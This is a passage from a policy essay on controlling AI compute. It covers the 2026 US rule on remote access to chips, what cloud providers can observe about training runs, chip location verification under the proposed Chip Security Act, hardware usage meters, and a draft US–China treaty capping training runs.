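The AI Diffusion Rule put this requirement in doubt. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule placed close allies in the top tier and China in the bottom one, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also controlled exports of the parameters of closed models, which developers do not release (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies and allied governments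 protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Parts of the rule had restated older guidance, and Morrison Foerster note that it was then unclear whether those parts still applied.

Chinese companies may have bought large numbers of chips through foreign subsidiaries over the following year. Tolomia (2026) reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that an anonymous paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied.

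A single unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. That is weak evidence, but 200,000 Blackwells would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, more than half of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 (though that total may already include some of them). Nvidia said the guidance didn't affect it, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the license requirement in a letter.

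The guidance did not require data centers to stop using, storing or servicing chips that were already running, so a subsidiary that had obtained its Blackwells in time could keep training on them.

### Why renting was legal

Renting was legally safer than buying through a subsidiary. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS regarded an export as something that leaves the country, such as a machine or a copy of a program, whereas a customer who runs a calculation on someone else's computer receives only the result.

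This was a reasonable position in 2009, when few people expected the answer to be a valuable AI model. It let a data center in Singapore serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent without breaking US law (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). By early 2026 renting had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

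One company can use the chips, another can operate them, and a third can own the building. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix along with Megaspeed. An inspector visiting such a building would find legally imported chips on Malaysian premises, and would have to read the contracts to learn who was using them.

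### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule attaches a license requirement to the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves one between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

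BIS will decide on these licenses case by case, as it has done for H200 sales to China since January. The rule's effect will therefore depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the score BIS uses to rate chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. It takes about 320 Blackwells, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

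With 760 H100s, a developer could complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to keep an unlicensed customer far from the frontier, but it would be too high for a halt like the one in the draft US–China agreement, which would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP.

A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of 46 data centers, together enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. BIS partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. That description clearly covers one operator with several buildings, but it's less clear whether it covers 46 unrelated operators connected only by a customer who has networked their machines. Morrison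 Foerster advises companies to send BIS comments on how it calculates the total.

The license requirement also applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips. An operator whose chips were imported to serve a Malaysian bank needs a license to rent them to Tencent, even if another company imported them. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

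The rule's main advantage over a ban on shipments is that it can affect chips that are already installed. The penalty BIS names for operators who miss the deadline is "future export restrictions". A cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips will take that seriously, but a front company that already has all the hardware it needs for one training run may not. BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Operators could face more serious consequences if BIS acted on those claims and won.

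Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user, are exempt. BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations and the Singaporean online retailer Sea as examples of businesses that would benefit. The exemption avoids needless damage to ordinary commerce, but the same chips can often be switched to training language models, so someone has to check that they are still being used for recommendations.

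The rule calls all of this hardware "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which US government documents now use instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. People who worry about AI catastrophe usually reserve "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than any human, but the rule covers ordinary AI chips, whatever model they run.

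### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing.

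Companies based in the United States don't need this license if the exporter sends reports to BIS. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a country license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Both still need a license if the chips will provide significant computing power to a Chinese company.

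The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters. The repeal has little immediate effect because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but it removes a worldwide licensing system that could have been useful for a halt. That system would have given BIS information about large chip purchases in nearly every country. The new rule provides this information only for five countries and those where BIS already required licenses, so a developer who wanted to avoid attention could build elsewhere.

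### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can stop a training run within minutes by disabling the customer's account. But to stop a dangerous project this way, the provider would first have to recognize it.

The provider can put a fairly tight limit on the size of any training run from its own billing records, because it knows how many chips the customer has, how fast they are and how long the customer has had them. It may not know the utilization, but that can't exceed 100%. A customer that rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days can't have performed more than about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at a realistic utilization of 40% the total would be about 10^26.

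The provider can also often tell training from inference without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals, so their network traffic and power use rise and fall together. Chips that answer users' questions are busier when users are awake, and they work in smaller groups that exchange little data with one another. This method is becoming less reliable because much of the work in training is now inference.

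A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run much more easily than it can see what the model is learning. Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and some chips can encrypt a customer's data during processing so that even the operator can't read it. Many large customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider can observe little except power use and network traffic. A provider could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs fairly well, but it would have trouble enforcing a rule against training a model for a particular task.

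Cutting off the customer may not end the project either. Developers save copies of a partly trained model throughout a run so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. A customer that keeps a copy elsewhere can continue with another provider from roughly where it stopped. To stop the run for good, every provider with enough chips would have to identify the customer and refuse it.

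### Customer identification

Banks must verify who their customers are before opening an account, and several proposals would apply the same requirement to cloud computing. The new rule partly does this by requiring data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by companies in China or other embargoed countries. Garekar expects every data center in Singapore will have to audit its clients' ownership to make sure they aren't shell companies.

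These checks would make it harder to rent through a company with no history and would leave records that investigators could compare across providers. But they would not reliably catch a convincing front company. Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner on paper and passed Nvidia's review, and a cloud provider would usually know less about a new customer than Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. An honest company could also pass the checks, rent a large cluster and then let someone else use it.

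Ownership checks would also be insufficient for a halt, because they establish a customer's nationality but not what it is training. An American startup planning a reckless training run would pass them easily. To catch it, the provider would have to ask every large customer what the computing power was for, check the answers against the electricity use and network traffic it could observe, and report the biggest runs to a regulator.

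The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was considering in early 2026, would confirm that export control law covers some foreign use of computers in the United States, according to IST. IST expects that enforcing it would require customer identification checks similar to those at banks. The November rule makes the bill less urgent for data centers abroad. But the rule seems not to cover chips that stay in American data centers, because they are never exported, even if a company in China is using them.

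### How much of the market providers control

Cloud controls are easier to apply when a few companies own most of the chips. The five largest owners, all American, hold 71% of the world's AI compute. Four of them run large cloud businesses, so the US government could reach most of the rental market by contacting a few companies.

The remaining 29% of the world total of about 17 million H100-equivalents is about 5 million, enough for more than 150 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. Some of this belongs to Chinese companies and to developers that use it themselves, but much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies that need customers. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Most don't specialize in AI, but a regulator would have to find out which ones do.

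A developer that owns its data centers has no provider to cut it off. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI belong to companies with their own chips, and at the end of 2025 they had just over half of the computing power used by the five best-supplied frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs and are more exposed. If governments began to use cloud access to control AI training, those companies would have a strong reason to buy their own hardware, and they could probably afford to. (A government can order a company to switch off its own machines, of course, but then it is simply regulating the developer, and the cloud adds nothing.)

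A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can move its most important work to data centers in China. It would have less computing power in total, and projects that no longer fit would have to wait or shrink. But the chips in China are more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so losing rented chips abroad would slow China's largest projects without keeping them below that size.

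### Objections in Southeast Asia

The governments and data center companies of Southeast Asia have the most to lose from the rule. Malaysia's data center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved.

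Much of the planned growth depended on Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". A property consultant in Johor was less pessimistic, saying that investors had become more selective but hadn't left, and that projects that relied on Chinese customers would have trouble raising money.

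Critics also object that the rule favors American companies. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local operators need licenses and Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't. The objection is fair on competition grounds, but the imbalance helps those who want cloud providers to be able to stop a dangerous project, because it shifts new chips toward a few large companies that already answer to US regulators.

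None of the host governments has refused to cooperate, but they want different things. Singapore said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country didn't want to be a hub for shipping American goods on to China and would examine data centers more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was asking its industry how the rule would affect investment.

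Malaysia's response has been the most mixed. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On December 1 he told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of the chips' buyers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the names. Enforcement should become easier as license applications come in, because they will identify the buyers of new chips, though not the owners of chips that arrived earlier.

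The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to any that kept Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold". He has good reason not to choose between the two countries, since the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor and China is tied with Singapore for second.

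Supporters of the rule answer that it only applies an existing policy consistently. BIS already required a license to sell these chips to a Chinese company, and calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is arbitrary, but it does little to help a Malaysian operator who signed contracts when they were legal, though the 90-day period and the possibility of a license may reduce the loss.

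The rule may also change soon. It is still interim, as Serene Nah, head of Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, has pointed out, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Such senior support may help it survive lobbying, but the White House could also give it up in exchange for concessions from Beijing. The AI Diffusion Rule was more ambitious, and the next administration abandoned it within four months.

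## Tracking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking that AI chips sold abroad haven't ended up in China or another embargoed country. American officials often lose track of exported chips, and Malaysia's trade minister had to ask the US government who had imported Nvidia chips into his country. The bill would not let anyone turn off a missing chip or limit what it can train. Engineers have proposed chips with such controls, which would be far more useful for halting a rival's project, but they are years away.

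### What the bill would require

Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the bill was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed the defense bill by early December.

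The bill's Republican sponsor offered a revised version in June. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-center chip that anyone exports, or moves between or within foreign countries. The department could choose among several methods and vary them by region and company. Auditors could visit the data center and count the chips. An American company, or another company the department trusts, could certify that it still has all of its chips, but an American company would also have to keep control of their operation, repair and disposal. The chips could respond to timed signals from a trusted server. The department could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

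The original bill would have required these mechanisms within 180 days. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a year is too long to wait if dangerous AI could arrive soon, and calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill passes.

The wording has also weakened. The version the House committee approved in March called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable" and required the department's final rule to include a duty to tell BIS about chips that failed. The June version requires only what the department's own study recommends and makes the duty to report failures optional. It also exempts chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

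### How a timed signal shows where a chip is

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Since the signal has to travel there and back,

greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

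A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the strait from a landmark server in Singapore. If it replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. Radio waves travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fiber, so a very cautious inspector would assume that a chip whose reply takes 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometers away. GPS would be less reliable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

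A fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one may mean very little, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the estimate, so a chip that is where it should be can appear to be in another country. Several landmark servers give a better answer than one, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always to tell which side of a border a chip is on.

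Timing alone shows only that something near the server replied. The method uses a secret key inside the chip to identify which chip replied. The server sends a new random number each time, and the chip uses its key to produce a digital signature for that number. The server checks the signature against a record of the chip's identity. Nobody can reuse an old reply, because its signature would be for a different number. A decoy computer in Johor could pass the message on to the real chip in Shenzhen, but it would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature.

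The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a device near the server could then answer for a chip anywhere in the world. James Petrie, a compute security expert, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain a suitable key. Nvidia could therefore add location checks by updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip.

### Chips that don't answer

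A data center doesn't need an internet connection to train a model, so an owner who wants to hide where the chips are can disconnect them. Some owners also have legitimate reasons to keep chips offline, such as protecting military secrets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that audits are meant for these owners.

An auditor doesn't have to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips in a data center are missing, a random sample of 50 will include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 40%.

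Owners can prepare for an audit if they know when it's coming. Rehman argues that the bill should call for random audits or visits at very short notice, not "periodic" audits. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An auditor who had each sampled chip sign a random number would be much harder to fool than one who read labels.

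Even without an audit, chips that stop responding to a server can be a useful warning. If tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips had suddenly done so, officials could have started asking questions within days, without having to compare the company's imports with its buildings. But the lack of a response doesn't show where the chips went, and the chips keep working. A project with enough of them could finish a large training run while investigators looked for it, though its electricity use might reveal it.

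### The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, but doesn't give its accuracy or the number of chips tested. Such a demonstration shows that the timing and signatures work when the owner cooperates, but it can't show how many false alarms there would be among millions of chips or how well the method would work against an owner trying to cheat.

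Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The free tool helps customers monitor the condition of their chips, check that they are genuine and see where they are. It estimates location from data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date. The tool was monitoring just over 100,000 chips at the time (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had shipped about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the tool covered at most about 1% of them.

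The new requirement would presumably have applied to Megaspeed, so it is an improvement. But a smuggler can still decline to run the software, and Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia's main power over a customer is to refuse to sell it more chips. Like the penalty in the November export rule, that threat won't deter a project that already has enough.

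### Arguments over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor who used to design chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

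Both statements could be true, because a company may be able to build a feature without knowing how reliable it would be on millions of chips. Trade associations want proof that tracking works "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the proof. Fleet Intelligence should now provide some of that proof, at least for customers who cooperate.

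Cost is a weak objection to timed signals. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, Nvidia sells a single rack of Blackwell chips for about $3.5 million. Audits and paperwork would probably cost more, and honest companies would bear much of the expense. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rule. He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get their chips.

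The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that companies would sell the same chips in the United States, including for sensitive government and military systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might learn where those chips are, or even disable them. Supporters reply that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that a timed signal reveals only a rough distance and none of the data a chip is processing. The June version doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security. Any new feature adds some risk, but one that can only respond to a timed signal is much less dangerous than one that can shut the chip down.

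Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. After Chinese regulators questioned the company about the H20 in the summer of 2025, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way into it. Timed signals need neither, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably suspect that a feature that reports a chip's location will eventually lead to one that disables it. Before he introduced the bill, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up.

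If customers lose trust in Nvidia, some may turn to Huawei, but it makes too few chips to supply many of them. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which could make tracked chips easier to buy in some countries.

One argument against the bill, that AI chips aren't being diverted, has nearly disappeared. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, but in his Senate testimony he said he believed smuggling was happening, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

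### Controlling what chips do

The bill's sponsors made it easier to accept by leaving out the controls that a halt would need most. The June version doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will work, or any physical change to make a chip trackable. The original Senate bill would have had the government study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, but the June version doesn't mention this.

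The simplest usage control is a meter that counts a chip's operations. An inspector could add up the counts from all of a developer's chips and compare the total with what the developer reported. H100s already have counters for operations and for traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware.

A stronger control is a license that runs out. The chip would start with an allowance of computation, and each calculation would use some of it. Once the allowance was used up, the chip would stop until it received a new license with a regulator's digital signature. The license would have to include a random number that the chip had just generated, so the owner couldn't use the same license twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a small circuit that Petrie designed for this, which needs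 fewer than 40,000 transistors. A chip could contain 10,000 copies, each able to block part of the chip's essential circuitry, so disabling a few would not be enough to bypass the license. All 10,000 would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Expiring licenses would largely solve the problem of offline chips, because a chip that stayed offline would use up its allowance and stop working. If each license allowed 30 days of full-time work, governments could stop a 90-day training run about a third of the way through by refusing to renew the licenses. They could stop smuggled chips the same way, even if nobody knew where the chips were. Expiring licenses come closer than any other chip policy to disabling GPUs worldwide.

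Many governments would find expiring chip licenses hard to accept, because whoever held the signing key could disable the chips that other countries' hospitals, banks and armies rely on. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses. Requiring signatures from several governments would reduce both dangers, but any one of those governments could then block a renewal. China would be unlikely to buy chips that the US government alone could turn off, so this control probably requires a treaty.

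Engineers could also limit how many chips can work together. Each chip might exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group of, say, 256 chips. A group that size could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, just under the limit of 10^24 in the draft US–China agreement, and would take about 31 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Most inference needs far fewer chips at once, so ordinary customers would notice little. Developers could still try to train across many groups connected by slower links, and they are getting better at this.

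### How ready these controls are

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are to deploy. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or finished systems exist. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The lowest rating, "speculative", is for ideas with no clear way to build them.

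| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Currently deployable | Misses chips that developers own, and customers who split their work among providers |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Currently deployable if the customer cooperates; otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work |
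| Measuring a building's electricity use | Currently deployable for finding large clusters; near-term for identifying AI training | Climate simulations and other large computing jobs can look similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype that resists tampering |

The software for recognizing AI training was 95% accurate in tests on ten kinds of models, but no users in those tests were trying to fool it. Ansari finds that, throughout the list, the methods that work today depend on cooperation, while the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters and limits built into the hardware, are the least developed.

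Tampering is hard to prevent because the owner has the chip and can study it for as long as necessary. Ansari compares three designs for a meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but weakest against a determined owner. Petrie's many small circuits offer redundancy but are exposed across the whole chip. The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but if it fails, nothing else protects the chip. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

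Ansari doesn't expect any design to keep out a government with a good laboratory. The paper proposes the more modest standard that tampering should leave traces, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals that show if someone has opened them. This could work well for chips in data centers that inspectors visit, but it would do much less about smuggled chips, because no inspector would see the traces.

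### Replacing the chips already in use

Hardly any chip in use today has a tamper-resistant usage control, but location checks could spread faster. Nvidia chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power in use, and most of them are less than two years old. Nearly all Nvidia chips of that age should contain the key that location checks need, so a firmware update could probably cover about half of the world's AI compute if the owners installed it. Google already tracks its own AI chips, according to TrendForce. But the bill's requirement applies to chips exported or moved after the rule takes effect, so chips that stay where they are could remain untracked.

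Four years after a new requirement, chips made before it would account for less than 3% of all computing power ever sold, if growth continues at the recent rate.

The old chips would still work, however. At the same growth rate, the world would have about 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Even if every later chip had a perfect meter, the older ones could carry out more than 1,300 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. They would remain useful for several years, so a halt would require governments to find them and collect or monitor them. The June version of the bill would help by letting the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

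Meters will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started now, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, China may already be mass-producing 7-nanometer chips on its own machines. Metered chips could therefore become common just as China stopped needing foreign suppliers, and Chinese factories would put meters in their own chips only if the Chinese government required it.

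## A draft US–China agreement to halt large training runs

Getting China to put meters in its own chips would probably take a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed draft of one, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2021 Yudkowsky knew of nothing unaided people could do to stop every rival AI project. His colleagues now think a treaty could do it, at least technically, if governments adopted it soon, but they admit that governments are not willing to.

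The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unlike an export control, it would cover chips already installed and bind the countries that control the chip supply.

### Limits on the size of training runs

The central rule is a training-compute threshold that would bar anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 total FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would also have to show them its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models from before the treaty but could not train them further with more than 10^23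 FLOP.

Developers can calculate a training run's compute in advance, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. If abilities could be predicted too, it would make more sense to ban dangerous ones than to ban large computations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests of a finished model can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Because the right compute limit falls as training methods improve, they propose that experts lower it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before.

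Governments have used compute thresholds mainly to decide who has to file reports. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The MIRI limit is much stricter. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The largest runs of late 2026 use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 5,000 times the limit.

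The draft agreement sets a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because training methods will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect. Other plans allow more compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the thresholds in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025.

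| Plan | Bans training above (FLOP) | Requires permission or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | 3,200 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be far easier to enforce, because a cheater would need a very large data center. It would also forbid the largest runs of late 2026. But developers could get permission to train new models with nearly twice as much compute as Grok 4.

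### The limit of 16 chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know about the chips, so the treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together, or had links faster than 25 gigabits per second. This definition is meant to stop an owner from calling one large cluster several small ones.

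Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which is more favorable to a cheater, and get 7.3 days and two years.

Anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the lower limit within weeks, and inspectors would probably never find out. The draft agreement accepts this risk because models of that size have been harmless so far. The ban at 10^24 is less likely to be broken, since few people would wait years for a model that would be out of date by the time it was trained.

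Splitting a training run across several legal clusters is a bigger problem. Ten clusters of 16 H100s, each in its own building, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if they worked together without losing much speed. The treaty forbids this, but inspectors wouldn't be watching any of the buildings.

### Finding the chips already in use

The treaty gives each country 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities, but the drafters' own schedule is slower for small clusters. Inspectors would start watching every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would take about two years.

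Starting with the largest sites would cover most of the world's AI chips quickly. Owners of large data centers could keep them and leave them where they are, but would have to allow inspectors and cameras inside. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to shared facilities and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Sales records are the natural place to start, because Nvidia and the server makers know whom they sold to. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments should be able to trace more, because they can demand records that Epoch AI can't see. But the buyer named in a sales record may have passed the chip on. In the Megaspeed case, investigators knew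 the buyer and still couldn't account for all the hardware.

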